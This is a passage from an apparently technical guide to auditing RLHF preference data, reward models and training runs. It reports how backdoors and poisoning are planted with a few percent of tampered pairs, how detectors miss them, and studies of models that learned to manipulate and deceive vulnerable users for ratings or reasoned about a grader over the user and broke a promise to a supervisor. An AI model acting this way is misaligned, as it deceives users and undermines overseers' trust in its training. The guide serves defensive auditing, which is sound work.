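Developers often combine several preference datasets. To see whether the datasets reward the same things, Movva and colleagues chose 12 general traits and had a language model compare the answers in 10,000 random pairs per dataset. The preferences in Reddit and LMArena were often the opposite of those in HH-RLHF, PRISM and Community Alignment. For example, flippant jokes made an answer more likely to be preferred in Reddit and LMArena but less likely in HH-RLHF.

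Suppose a developer trains on equal numbers of pairs from LMArena and HH-RLHF. According to the table, refusals win about 35% of the relevant LMArena pairs and about 57% of the relevant HH-RLHF pairs. More of the relevant pairs come from LMArena, so refusals win about 43% overall. This figure is rough because the two features don't cover exactly the same requests.

Training can largely override the preferences of HH-RLHF's annotators rather than produce a compromise. If the starting model refuses half the time and the KL penalty is weak (β = 0.1, as in the earlier example), the best policy for a reward model fitted to that 43% refuses only about 5% of the time. The developer would do better to decide which dataset to use for refusals and remove the refusal pairs from the other.

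### Written principles instead of features

An auditor can also ask a language model what the labels seem to reward. In constitutional AI, a model judges answers by a list of written principles, called a constitution. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024) reversed this in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, starting from the labels and looking for a short list of principles that would reproduce them.

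A language model reads individual pairs and proposes principles that might explain each choice, such as "select the more polite output". The software groups similar principles and keeps one from each group. For each pair, a model then marks which answer each principle favours, or that the principle isn't relevant. The software keeps only the principles that agree with the labels more often than they disagree and apply to at least 10% of the data.

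High agreement on ordinary data would prove little, because language models already share many common human preferences. Findeis and colleagues therefore also reversed the labels in AlpacaEval, a set of 648 comparisons. They derived principles from 65 pairs and tested them on 65 others. GPT-4o agreed with 27% of the reversed labels without the principles and 66% with them. When the researchers used all 648 pairs, half to derive the principles and half to test them, the figures were 34% and 61%. The principles clearly captured some of the reversed preferences, but GPT-4o still disagreed with more than a third of the labels. The result also depends on which model is the judge, since GPT-3.5 Turbo did no better than chance with the same principles.

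The team also looked for biases by generating 400 candidate principles and testing the suspicious ones on about 13,000 pairs. A preference for numbered lists matched 62% of the labels in LMArena's data and 72% in PRISM's, among the pairs where it applied. A principle that favours neutrality over information matched 58% in PRISM but only 41% in LMArena, which is more evidence that the two datasets reflect different preferences.

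Movva and colleagues compared the two methods on five datasets, taking the top ten features or principles for each. Of their own 50 features, 43 were statistically significant predictors of the labels, compared with 28 of the 50 principles. The principles missed LMArena voters' preferences for unsafe answers and formatted text. But they did better on PKU-SafeRLHF, and the earlier search with 400 candidates had found the preference for numbered lists, so the settings clearly matter. When the researchers put both lists into one regression, 34 features and 21 principles remained significant, which is a good reason to use both methods.

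Written principles work even with very little data. Findeis and colleagues wrote personal constitutions for two LMArena users, using 9 votes from one and 12 from the other. But several constitutions may explain the same labels equally well, so a constitution should not be read as a record of how the annotators reasoned.

### Relabelling a thousand pairs

Once an auditor has found an unwanted preference, the developer can try to remove it from the data. Movva and colleagues did this for LMArena's preference against refusals. They ranked the pairs by the strength of the refusal feature, swapped the chosen and rejected answers in up to 1,000 of the top-ranked pairs, and used the edited data to train a reward model based on Llama 3.2 3B. They tested the model on RewardBench 2, which checks whether a reward model gives the best answer the highest score.

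With the original labels, the reward model got 8.9% of the safety questions right, far below the 25% expected from guessing. It had learned to prefer unsafe answers. After 1,000 swaps it got 46.2% right, a gain of 37 percentage points, which appears as 37% in the paper's summary. Accuracy on the other parts of the benchmark, including maths and instruction following, stayed within the original model's 95% confidence interval.

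The two LMArena releases contained roughly 240,000 votes before filtering, so swapping a small number of labels had a large effect. But the corrected model still got more than half of the safety questions wrong, and the researchers did not use it to train a chat model. Some of the swaps are also debatable. In one of the pairs with the strongest refusal feature, a chatbot refused to write an interview with a plane-crash survivor who seems to have eaten her companions. Many people would call that refusal overcautious, and swapping the label rewards it. Someone should read a sample of the swapped pairs before the developer trains on them.

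LMArena also uses its votes to rank models, and the same 1,000 swaps changed the scores of 16 of 30 models by at least 50 points.

### How much tampering it takes

If 1,000 well-chosen labels can make a reward model much safer, someone with access to the data could use a similar number to make it worse. Researchers have measured this by tampering with their own training data.

In the newest of these experiments, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor in open models with up to 8 billion parameters and measured how often the models gave harmful answers when the hidden phrase was present (*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*). The result depended on the training method. With direct preference optimisation (DPO), which updates the policy from the pairs without a reward model, tampering with 1.5% of the pairs led to harmful answers 92.8% of the time, and tampering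 with 2% led to them 100% of the time. With a reward model and reinforcement learning, tampering with 5% of the pairs had almost no effect.

That second result is less reassuring than it looks. When Sanderson and colleagues also tampered with 2% of the refusal examples used in instruction tuning (about 90 examples), the backdoor worked in the larger models, though not in the smallest. Tampering only with the instruction examples had seemed harmless too, because clean preference training brought the backdoor's success rate back to nearly zero, so an auditor who tested each stage separately would have passed both.

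Estimates vary of how much preference data an attacker must poison. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) cites a theoretical analysis by Nika and colleagues, who found that an attacker might have to add many pairs. *SAFER* (2025), however, cites Pathmanathan and colleagues, who planted backdoors through DPO by poisoning as little as 0.5% of the data, and Wu and colleagues, who manipulated models by flipping 0.3% of the labels.

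In *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) tampered with 3% of HH-RLHF to make 22 models mention particular brands or political topics when a trigger was present. The average increase in mentions ranged from less than 1 percentage point to about 82, depending on the model. Without the trigger, most models behaved almost normally, so ordinary tests would probably have missed the change. Larger models were more vulnerable in one model family and less vulnerable in another.

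Fu and colleagues also varied the share of tampered pairs from 0.01% to 5% and found that the logarithm of the number of mentions rose roughly linearly with that share. They conclude that even minimal tampering can change behaviour substantially, but some of their fitted lines suggest otherwise. For Llama 3 8B and one car brand, each additional percentage point of tampered pairs multiplied the mentions by about four. With 0.5% of pairs tampered with, the line implies an increase from 0.06% of answers to 0.12%, which few people would notice.

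Training methods designed for noisy labels may not help much. Fu and colleagues separately tested a version of DPO built to tolerate mislabelled pairs, and it reduced the average damage only from 30.0 to 28.6 points. Tampered labels all push in the same direction, unlike honest mistakes, which tend to point in many.

### Searching for tampered records

The auditor starts with provenance, the record of where each preference pair came from. Fu and colleagues note that model owners usually lack the full history of their preference data. Besides the labelling records described earlier, the auditor needs to know which supplier provided each pair and whether the file used for training is the one delivered. Pairs without a history should stay out of training until someone has explained where they came from.

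The auditor then looks for near-identical prompts, phrases that occur unusually often, and deliveries whose labels contradict the rest of the data. If annotators generally choose the safer answer 80% of the time but choose it only 10% of the time in 300 pairs from one account, someone should read those pairs. The feature analysis described above is too coarse to find such patterns reliably. Every feature reported for the seven datasets occurs in at least about 1% of pairs, so a pattern in 0.5% of them would probably not get its own feature.

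Automatic detectors have a mixed record. In *The Alignment Illusion* (2025), researchers tampered with preference pairs for image generation, then tried to detect them from their reward scores. The detectors caught at most 8.6% of the tampered pairs and wrongly flagged 5% of the clean ones. In a dataset of 100,000 pairs with 500 tampered ones, they would flag about 5,000 pairs and find at most 43 of the tampered ones. At best, about one flagged pair in 117 would be tampered, compared with one in 200 in a random sample.

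Results on other kinds of training data range from worse to much better. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) tested a filter for unusual text with false alarms limited to 5%. On one task, it caught only 2.8% of the tampered examples, fewer than random flagging would have caught. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested three anomaly detectors and a language-model judge, and most configurations found no tampered examples because the examples looked like ordinary, relevant text. By contrast, the filter in *TraceGuard* (2026) caught 98.4% of tampered records in multimodal data with 5.4% false alarms. In the example of 100,000, those rates would leave few enough flagged records for people to check, and one in 12 of them would be tampered. The filter may not do as well on preference pairs.

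Reviewers should therefore also read a random sample. For a 95% chance of drawing at least one record from a tampered 0.5%, the equation behind the rule of three gives the sample size:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(0.995) ≈ 597.6

So the sample needs 598 records, and more if reviewers don't recognise every tampered record they see.

| Share of records tampered | Reviewers recognise all | Reviewers recognise half | Reviewers recognise one in ten |
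|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 119 | 598 |
| 1.5% | 199 | 398 | 1,996 |
| 0.5% | 598 | 1,197 | 5,990 |
| 0.3% | 998 | 1,996 | 9,985 |

The right-hand column may be the realistic one, because a single tampered pair often looks like an ordinary mistake, and those are common. If annotators get 15% of labels wrong, as in the earlier estimate, a sample of 598 contains about 90 honest errors and three tampered records. Reviewers are more likely to notice the three if they list all the wrong labels together and look for a shared phrase, topic or source.

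Good provenance records also let the auditor concentrate on a suspicious source. Suppose one supplier provided 5% of the data and all of the tampered records. Then 10% of that supplier's records are tampered, and a random sample of 29 of its records is enough for a 95% chance of finding at least one tampered record.

### What an audit of the pairs misses

Analyzing the labels can't reveal a preference about a quality that never varied between the paired answers. If every answer in the dataset is overconfident, the audit will show no preference for overconfidence, and the trained model may be overconfident anyway. The auditor has to check which of the qualities the developer cares about are missing from the preferences the data can measure.

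Other qualities vary in ways that are hard to recognise from the text. For example, a correct dosage and a wrong one can appear in nearly identical sentences. Movva and colleagues left out questions with objective answers partly because embeddings are unlikely to capture correctness. Their features also ignore the prompt, although the same answer may be good for one question and bad for another. Accounting for how prompts and answers interact raised the AUC of embedding-based predictions on HH-RLHF from 0.647 to 0.674. A list of 32 features can also miss visible differences. With 128 features, the researchers found 72 distinct differences in Community Alignment, compared with 24 at the usual setting. When another model wrote the answers, the trained model may also pick up faults that no feature identifies.

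Auditors also can't tell from the preference pairs alone how far training will amplify a preference, because that depends on the KL penalty as well as on the labels.

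## Auditing the reward signals

After the labels, the auditor checks the reward model, whose scores will steer training. Good labels don't guarantee a good reward model, because developers build reward models from language models that have biases of their own. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) examined ten leading open reward models, partly by scoring every token (a word or piece of a word) in the vocabulary as if it were a complete answer. Reward models built on Meta's Llama favoured words related to agency, while those built on Google's Gemma favoured words related to communion, the psychologists' term for warmth and connection. The underlying language models already differed in the same way. Two developers who start from different language models could therefore use identical labels and still end up with reward models that favour different values.

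The auditor lists the reward signals, tests their accuracy on pairs kept out of training, and scores matched answers that differ in one attribute. The auditor also tests the signals together and examines the reward model's internals.

### Listing the signals

For each signal, the list should give what produces the score, its version, its weight and the prompts it applies to. The prompts are easy to leave out. In Meta's experiment with heart reactions, Han and colleagues gave each of their three reward models its own set of prompts. The safety reward scored answers to adversarial prompts, and the heart reward scored answers to prompts from ordinary use. An answer in the heart-reaction set only had to earn a heart, which may have made it easier for the policy to learn its "Sending Love" sign-offs. A table of weights without the prompts would wrongly suggest that every answer had to satisfy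 all three rewards.

### Accuracy on held-out pairs

The basic accuracy test measures how often the reward model scores the answer annotators chose above the one they rejected, using pairs held out from training. The result depends on how many people labelled each test pair.

Suppose a reward model identifies the better answer 80% of the time and each annotator mislabels 15% of pairs, as in the earlier estimate. The model will match a single annotator's label on

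0.80 × 0.85 + 0.20 × 0.15 = 0.71

or 71% of pairs. A reward model that is right 90% of the time would match 78%, so a 10-point improvement looks like 7 points. If three annotators label each test pair and the majority decides, the two models score about 76% and 85%, which is much closer to the true difference.

A reward model's measured accuracy depends on how its test pairs were labelled. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta trains the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Training a reward model on new preference data raised its accuracy from 59.0% to 60.2% at best on test pairs with one randomly chosen label, and from 66.8% to about 71% on pairs where three annotators agreed. Unanimous labels are less noisy, but those pairs are probably also easier, so an auditor should report both figures.

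The age of the test pairs matters too. One of Meta's reward models, trained on data up to September 2024, got 72.5% of the September pairs right but only 56–58% of pairs from the next three batches. On pairs that annotators had labelled while chatting with a character, its accuracy on the later batches was 50–51%, about chance. A random sample of the September data would not have shown this decline, so auditors should test on the newest batch before anyone trains on it.

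### What benchmark scores predict

Public benchmarks let a developer compare reward models without collecting test pairs, but a high score doesn't always lead to a good policy. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that among the top reward models of the time, higher scores on RewardBench, the first benchmark of this kind, correlated with worse results after training. *RM-Bench* (2024) tests whether reward models detect subtle errors and ignore style. Its scores did track how much a reward model improved answers on a narrower task, picking the best of several attempts at code and maths problems.

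*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor to RewardBench, with 1,865 prompts, most of them unpublished questions from real users. In five of its six domains, each question has one correct answer among four. The sixth domain, Ties, has questions with several correct answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A reward model should score every correct answer to these questions above every wrong one, without strongly preferring one correct answer over another.

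Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, an open model, had the highest average score in the paper, 84.1%, and still led the leaderboard in early 2026. It scored 98.4% for staying on topic but only 66.3% for following precise instructions.

Malik and colleagues then checked whether these scores predict how well reward models perform in use. They had a language model write 16 answers to each question and had each of 113 reward models pick the best one. The correlation between a reward model's benchmark score and the quality of its picks was 0.87. The benchmark predicted much less when they used 17 reward models for reinforcement learning. Reward models that scored from 49.8% to 68.5% produced similarly good policies.

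Malik and colleagues found that a reward model's benchmark score mattered less than whether it came from the same model family as the policy. When the families differed, the policy often failed to improve even with a top-scoring reward model. They advise developers to apply a good reward model's training recipe to their own starting model rather than download the finished reward model. A short trial run with the actual policy is also a better test than a leaderboard. However, they graded their trained policies on tasks such as maths and coding, which wouldn't reveal a habit like flattery.

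A reward model can also score well on a benchmark for the wrong reason. *UNMASK* (2026) describes a search for shortcuts in RewardBench 2. Apologetic refusals were an almost perfect clue to the right answer in the safety domain, and headings were a clue in the factuality domain. Each safety question has one answer that refuses and three that comply, so a reward model that favours every refusal would score very well. The 1,000 swapped refusal labels described earlier could therefore have raised the safety score without teaching the reward model when a refusal is appropriate.

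### Changing one attribute at a time

A matched-pair test shows what moves the score. The auditor takes an answer, produces a version with a certain attribute and a version without it, and has the reward model score both. The attribute might be opening with praise for the user's question. Suppose the version with praise scores higher in 124 of 200 pairs, or 62%. If praise made no difference, the expected share would be 50%, with a standard error of

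√(0.5 × 0.5 / 200) ≈ 0.035

The result is (0.62 − 0.50) / 0.035 ≈ 3.4 standard errors above chance. A gap that large in either direction would occur by luck about 7 times in 10,000. If the auditor tests many attributes, some will look significant by luck, so the usual adjustment, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With 50 attributes the threshold is 0.1%, or about 3.3 standard errors, so the result for praise is only just significant, and it would not be with 100 attributes.

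The auditor should also report the average difference in score. If praise raises the score by 0.1 points in 124 pairs and lowers it by 0.5 in the other 76, it helps in most pairs but lowers the average by 0.13. The average also gives a rough idea of what training will do. Under the objective from the first section, if an attribute adds d points to otherwise equal answers, the best policy's odds of producing it are e^(d/β) times the starting model's. Suppose 10% of the starting model's answers open with praise and praise adds 0.2 points. The share rises to 12% at β = 1 and to 45% at β = 0.1.

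Edited pairs support a causal claim because the two answers differ only in the attribute being tested. In naturally occurring answers, attributes are correlated. For example, answers with bullet points may also be more complete, so a reward model that responded only to completeness would still give them higher scores on average. If the auditor formats one answer with and without bullets, both versions contain the same information, and a consistent difference in score has to come from the bullets.

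Natural pairs are still useful, because they show which attributes training is likely to increase, whatever the reason. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) describes a policy that used the keyword "AI" in its better answers. Even a reward model with no bias towards the keyword would then score answers containing it higher, because they were better. The researchers also ran a matched test on 1,000 prompts, with GPT-4.1-mini writing similar answers with and without the keyword. All three reward models they had trained with methods designed for robustness favoured the keyword, one of them in 96.8% of pairs.

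The same design works for attributes of people. *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models* (2025) put short phrases naming a demographic group in front of the answers and measured how the scores changed. It found racial and gender bias in reward models trained on various open datasets, across every model architecture tested.

### Searching for biases automatically

A matched-pair test covers only the attributes that somebody thought to test. *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) uses language models to propose attributes instead. The software gives a language model several scored answers to a prompt and asks which attributes seem to go with high scores. It then rewrites answers to add or remove each attribute, keeps the most promising attributes, asks for variations on them and repeats the process. An attribute counts as a bias if the reward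 model scores answers with it higher on average and a second judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, usually prefers the answer without it.

The rewriting is the weak point, since a model that adds a caveat may also improve the grammar. Wang and colleagues therefore rewrote both versions of each answer so that both would have the rewriter's style. For the final tests, they used rewriters from three companies and looked for effects that held across them. As a control, auditors could have the rewriter paraphrase the answer without changing the attribute, to see how much rewriting alone changes the score.

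The researchers ran the search on the Skywork model that leads RewardBench 2. They first checked known formatting biases and found that these depended on the kind of question.

| What the rewrite adds | Average change in score, mixed prompts | Average change in score, how-to questions |
|---|---|---|
| Bold text | +0.39 | +1.04 |
| Lists | +0.02 | +2.30 |
| Exclamation marks | −1.02 | −0.64 |
| Emojis | −2.20 | −1.48 |

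Lists add 2.3 points to the scores of answers to how-to questions, but an auditor who tested lists only on mixed prompts would find no effect. Lists may well suit how-to questions, so a strong preference like this is not always a fault.

The search covered 20 topics and produced 17 candidate biases, 10 of which held up in the final test. The strangest was a preference for three spaces between words in answers about politics. A typo in one sampled answer led to its discovery. The software tried spelling mistakes and repeated words, which lowered the score, and then extra spaces, which raised it.

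A more worrying result of the search was that the reward model gave higher scores to answers about made-up events when they included unsourced quotations from officials. Wang and colleagues then had the rewriters add subtly false details about the events. This raised the score by 2.52 points on average, a gap at which a reward model predicts that people would choose the higher-scoring answer 93% of the time. Claude preferred the version with false details in only 15.6% of comparisons. The same reward model scored 84.6% on RewardBench 2's factuality questions.

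The search probably misses rare attributes. When the researchers planted biases in a reward model, the search found them most reliably if a moderate share of the sampled answers already had the relevant attribute. The researchers also tested only one family of reward models, with invented prompts. In *One Bias After Another* (2026), Fein, Lamparth and colleagues used different methods to test five reward models, including the same Skywork model. They still found biases involving length, sycophancy and overconfidence, which researchers had known about for years. They also found that scores depended on the order of answer options and on whether the text matched the style of a particular language model.

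A bias found in an audit can be reduced with or without retraining the reward model. *RewardExplainer* (2026) found six suspicious patterns from only 50 pairs of answers, then trained three reward models on examples designed to break those patterns. This improved the models' results on two benchmarks of reward-model bias and mostly preserved their general accuracy. *BiasReducer* (2026) reduces bias without retraining. It uses controlled rewrites to learn how the reward model represents an attribute such as length, then adjusts the final layer so that the attribute affects the score less.

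Fixing the reward may not correct the policy's behaviour. Nie and colleagues removed every emoji from the answers before the reward model scored them, so the reward could not favour emojis. The average number of emojis per answer still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. They concluded that the policy was copying the style of earlier messages in the conversation, so the training prompts needed cleaning as well.

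### Testing the signals together

A signal's influence on the total depends on both its weight and how much its scores vary. If helpfulness scores have a weight of 0.7 and typically vary by 0.5 points between answers to the same prompt, they move the total by 0.35. Safety scores with a weight of 0.3 that vary by 2 points move it by 0.6, so safety would decide more of the comparisons despite its smaller weight. The auditor should measure the variation within each prompt, because scores for different prompts may not be comparable. At Meta, for example, longer conversations got lower scores regardless of quality.

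Combining signals can also reverse the effect of an attribute. Suppose flattery changes the helpfulness score by −0.1, the safety score by 0 and the predicted user rating by +0.5. With weights of 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1, flattery changes the total by

0.7 × (−0.1) + 0.3 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.5 = −0.02

so training slightly discourages it. If the developer raises the weight on user ratings to 0.3, the change becomes +0.08 and training encourages flattery. None of the three signals has changed, and an audit of each one alone would give the same results as before. The auditor should therefore score the matched pairs with the full mix, and again whenever someone changes a weight. OpenAI's GPT‑4o update of April 2025, covered later with release decisions, is the best-known case of a new mix with an effect that nobody intended.

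### The goblin investigation

The first section took examples from OpenAI's goblin case. The full account, which the company published in April 2026, describes a reward audit that started from a symptom.

After OpenAI released GPT‑5.1, users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI checked for verbal tics in November 2025 and found that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen 175% since the launch and its use of "gremlin" 52%, but nobody found the increases especially alarming at the time.

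When GPT‑5.4 came out a few months later, both users and staff noticed even more of these creatures. This time the company looked at where the mentions came from. The "Nerdy" personality, whose instructions asked for a playful mentor who undercuts pretension, produced 2.5% of responses and 66.7% of goblin mentions. Per response, that is

(66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 78

times as many mentions as in the rest of ChatGPT. A general fashion for goblins on the internet would have affected all the personalities more evenly.

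Engineers then used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to compare how each reward signal scored answers to the same training task with and without the creature words. The reward for the Nerdy personality stood out because it gave higher scores to answers with the creature words in 76.2% of datasets. OpenAI did not say how many datasets there were. The result would be 2.4 standard errors above chance if it was 16 out of 21 datasets, and 7.6 if it was 160 out of 210. The conclusion doesn't depend on this number, because the rest of the evidence also supports it.

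These answers occurred naturally, so the reward may have favoured playfulness in general, with goblins as only one part of it. Later findings fit that explanation. When the engineers searched the example answers for GPT‑5.5, they also found too many mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, although most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

The habit also spread to answers given without the Nerdy instructions, and the model's own answers carried it into later training data. OpenAI withdrew the personality in March, removed the reward and filtered the data, but GPT‑5.5 was already in training by then. Employees who tried it in Codex noticed the goblins immediately, and the company added an instruction to avoid them. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* (2026), the instruction also rules out the other creatures, including pigeons, unless they are clearly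 relevant.

OpenAI's usual warning signs, a falling test score or a jump in a training metric, never appeared. The November word count measured the problem but not its cause. At every stage, people using the models noticed the fault first. A matched-pair test of the Nerdy reward could have caught it before training, but only if someone had thought to test creature metaphors. An automatic search might have missed them too, if they were rare in the sampled answers.

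A safeguard that takes less work is to compare how often each word appears in responses from successive versions of the model. Suppose "goblin" appeared in 1 response in 10,000 before GPT‑5.1 and 2.75 in 10,000 afterwards. With 300,000 responses from each version, the counts would be about 30 and 83. That difference, about 5 standard errors, is large enough to stand out even among 50,000 words, so auditors don't need to know in advance which word to look for. They should repeat the comparison for each personality, since a personality with few users has little effect on the overall count.

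### User ratings as a reward

Users' reactions are a tempting reward signal because they are cheap to collect and come from the people the product is for. Han and colleagues chose heart reactions partly because they were related to whether new users came back. Users whose share of hearts on the first day was 10 percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of being active in the second week. For thumbs-up ratings, the odds were 5% higher.

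Across ten versions of Meta's chatbot, the average score from Han and colleagues' reward model on 10,000 fixed prompts had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in heart reactions during A/B tests. They suggest using the score to help decide on releases. But they had not trained any of those ten versions to earn hearts. Training a policy on the score can produce new behavior that raises it, and the correlation may no longer hold.

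Nie and colleagues found four reasons not to train a policy directly on predicted reactions. Users often give a thumbs-up to the final answer but not to the clarifying question before it, so the reward favours long answers over questions. They also tend to rate at the end of a conversation, when the model says something like "have a good night", so the reward favours pleasantries and flattery. Some activities, such as romantic role-play, have a different ratio of positive to negative ratings from others, so a reward model can predict ratings from the activity rather than the quality of the answer. A user's mood earlier in the conversation also affects how they rate the latest answer. Meta now uses predicted reactions only to help choose which sampled answers become training examples.

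These biases come from the habits of ordinary users. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024) studied what happens when some users are easy to manipulate. Language models trained on ratings from simulated users reliably learned to manipulate and deceive them for better ratings. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable, the models learned to recognise and manipulate those users while behaving normally with everyone else.

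Manipulation that affects only a small group of users is very hard to see in average ratings. If it doubled approval among the vulnerable 2% of users from 50% to 100%, overall approval would rise by 1 percentage point, which would look like a small success. A random sample of 200 conversations would include about four with vulnerable users. The experiment used simulated users, so we can't infer from it how often this happens in real products, but it is a good reason to examine ratings by type of user.

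To get more information from users' behaviour, *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) proposes predicting several behaviours over different periods, instead of the one reaction that Han and colleagues predicted. If a change to the model raises one behaviour and lowers another, the developer can see which one the policy is exploiting and penalise it. This helps only if the harm appears in data the company records.

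### Looking inside the reward model

An ordinary reward model gives a number and no reasons. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, built one whose score is a sum of separate parts:

r(x, y) = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w_M z_M

Each z measures how strongly one feature is present in the answer, and each w is the weight the reward model learned for that feature. The features come from a sparse autoencoder applied to the reward model's internal activity. The previous section used the same kind of network to find differences between paired answers. A model the size of Llama 3 8B has 65,536 features, of which at most 192 are active for any answer. GPT-4o describes each feature based on texts that activate it.

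An auditor can then list the features with the largest weights and look for ones that shouldn't matter. The developer can change a weight directly without affecting answers where the feature is inactive. The interpretable design doesn't seem to reduce accuracy much. In Malik and colleagues' results, a version of this model scored 73.8% on RewardBench 2, compared with 73.1% for an ordinary 8-billion-parameter model from Skywork, whose preference data Zhang and colleagues used.

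The descriptions need careful reading, though. One feature with a positive weight is described as calculations and programming. Because that is a subject, both answers to a maths question would probably activate the feature, so its weight may be a poor guide to which answer wins. *SparseRM* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) instead selects features by the difference in how often they are active in good and bad answers. Its reward model uses 256 of these features and was competitive with conventional reward models on truthfulness and safety after training on about 1,000 labelled examples.

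Features can also explain an existing reward model. In *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), Riggs and Brinkmann found features in a 7-billion-parameter model that strongly affected its scores, and used them to write bad answers that scored well. But the features didn't account for all the differences in score. A reader commented under the post that it wasn't obvious how the method compares with reading high-scoring answers and looking for patterns. Auditors should probably read the answers first, then use features to follow up on what they find.

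### Does the model follow the grader or the user?

These checks all examine the reward, but the policy may also have learned to pursue the reward itself. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a joint project of OpenAI and Apollo Research, gives an example from a model late in training. A user asked for a random odd number, but a stray block of data indicated that the grader rewarded even ones. The model reasoned about the grader and answered 4.

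To measure this tendency, the researchers train two copies of a model on invented articles and textbooks. In the first copy's documents, graders reward list comprehensions (a compact way of writing loops in Python) and OpenAI's leadership prefers ordinary loops. In the second copy's documents, the preferences are reversed. Both copies then do the same coding tasks, and the researchers calculate

grader gap = share of comprehensions in copy 1 − share of comprehensions in copy 2

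If the first copy uses comprehensions 80% of the time and the second 20%, the gap is 60 percentage points and the model is following the grader. The gap is negative if the model follows the leadership and zero if it ignores both. It matters that the two authorities disagree, because a model told only that graders like comprehensions might use them because it inferred that users like them too.

Højmark and colleagues applied the test to several checkpoints from an OpenAI o3 training run that included no safety training. The gap in favour of the grader grew during reinforcement learning, while the gaps between other authorities, such as the user and the leadership, stayed near zero. The late checkpoint's honesty also depended much more on what it believed the grader rewarded. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool and could then finish the task only by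 breaking that promise.

The researchers checked the gap measure by testing a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained to exploit flaws in its rewards. Its average gap was 86 points, versus 33 for the unmodified model. They also trained three models, each to please the user, the grader or the leadership, and on short Python tasks the test identified the right authority each time. Most of the measurements concern coding style, and the o3 results come from one run without safety training, so they don't show how strongly released models follow a grader.

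Reward-seeking would make flaws in the reward more dangerous. Wang and colleagues point out that a policy may never learn to exploit a reward model's preference for an oddity like triple spacing, because its normal answers contain no triple spacing to reinforce. A model that reasons about its grader could try such oddities deliberately.

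## Monitoring the training run and returning to a checkpoint

A reward audit uses answers that exist before training starts. During training, the policy generates new answers that nobody has audited, and it produces more of whatever scores well. The team therefore has to monitor the run and save checkpoints, which are copies of the model that the team can return to if something goes wrong.

### What to record

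Every measurement needs a baseline, so the team should take all of them on the starting model before the first update.

The team should log each reward signal separately, because the total reward can rise while one signal falls, as in the earlier flattery example.

The KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved, but not whether the change improved it. It can also stay small when a serious change affects few prompts. Suppose that on 1% of prompts the starting model gives a certain harmful answer one time in 1,000, and the trained policy gives it every time. The KL divergence on those prompts is ln(1,000), or 6.9, but they add only 0.07 to the average over all prompts.

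Some training software automatically adjusts the KL penalty coefficient, β, to hold the divergence near a target. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI (2019) changed β by up to 2% at a time in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. A chart of the KL divergence then stays fairly flat even if a larger penalty is needed to keep it there, so the team should log β as well.

Answer length is easy to measure and worth plotting against reward, since reward models often favour longer answers. To track refusals, the team needs two fixed sets of prompts, one harmful and one harmless, because a single refusal rate could stay the same while the policy starts refusing harmless requests and complying with harmful ones.

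People should also read a sample of answers at every check. By the calculation used earlier for tampered records, if a habit appears in 5% of the model's answers, a random sample of 59 has a 95% chance of including at least one example. They should read the highest-scoring answers too, where an exploited flaw is most likely to show up. Software can suggest other answers to read. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025), answers that exploited the reward were outliers in the reward model's internal representation, although GPT-4 decided which answers counted as exploiting it.

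The team needs a rating of answer quality that isn't used in the reward. Without one, it can't tell whether a rising reward means better answers.

### The over-optimisation curve

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured over-optimisation by replacing human annotators with a reward model of 6 billion parameters, whose score counted as the true reward. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, most of which the researchers used to train smaller reward models. When they trained a policy on a smaller model's score, the true reward rose at first and then fell, while the score used in training kept rising. For reinforcement learning, the true reward followed this formula:

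R(d) = d × (a − b × ln d), where d = √KL

R is the gain over the starting model, and a and b are constants fitted to the results. R peaks where its slope, a − b − b × ln d, equals zero. Larger reward models had a smaller b, which delays the peak. With illustrative values of a = 1 and b = 0.4, the peak is at ln d = 1.5, so d is about 4.5 and the KL divergence, d², is about 20.

| KL divergence | d | True reward |
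|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 2.00 | 1.45 |
| 10 | 3.16 | 1.71 |
| 20 | 4.47 | 1.79 |
| 40 | 6.32 | 1.66 |
| 100 | 10.00 | 0.79 |

The whole gain is gone by a KL of about 148. Stopping too early loses less of the gain than stopping too late. The gain is still 1.45 at a fifth of the best KL, but only 0.79 at five times the best KL.

In these experiments, a KL penalty made the policy settle at a smaller KL but didn't improve the curve. Its effect on the true reward was the same as stopping early, though the researchers warned that this could depend on the training settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), which measured quality by GPT-4-judged win rates, found that the same formula also fits methods that train directly on preference pairs. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), over-optimisation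 with those methods can begin before the first pass through the data ends. Stopping after one pass is therefore not a safe rule.

### Newer tests of the curve

More preference data should allow a policy to move further before quality falls, but perhaps not by much. In the theory of Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, the best achievable gain grows roughly with

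√min(ln M, K)

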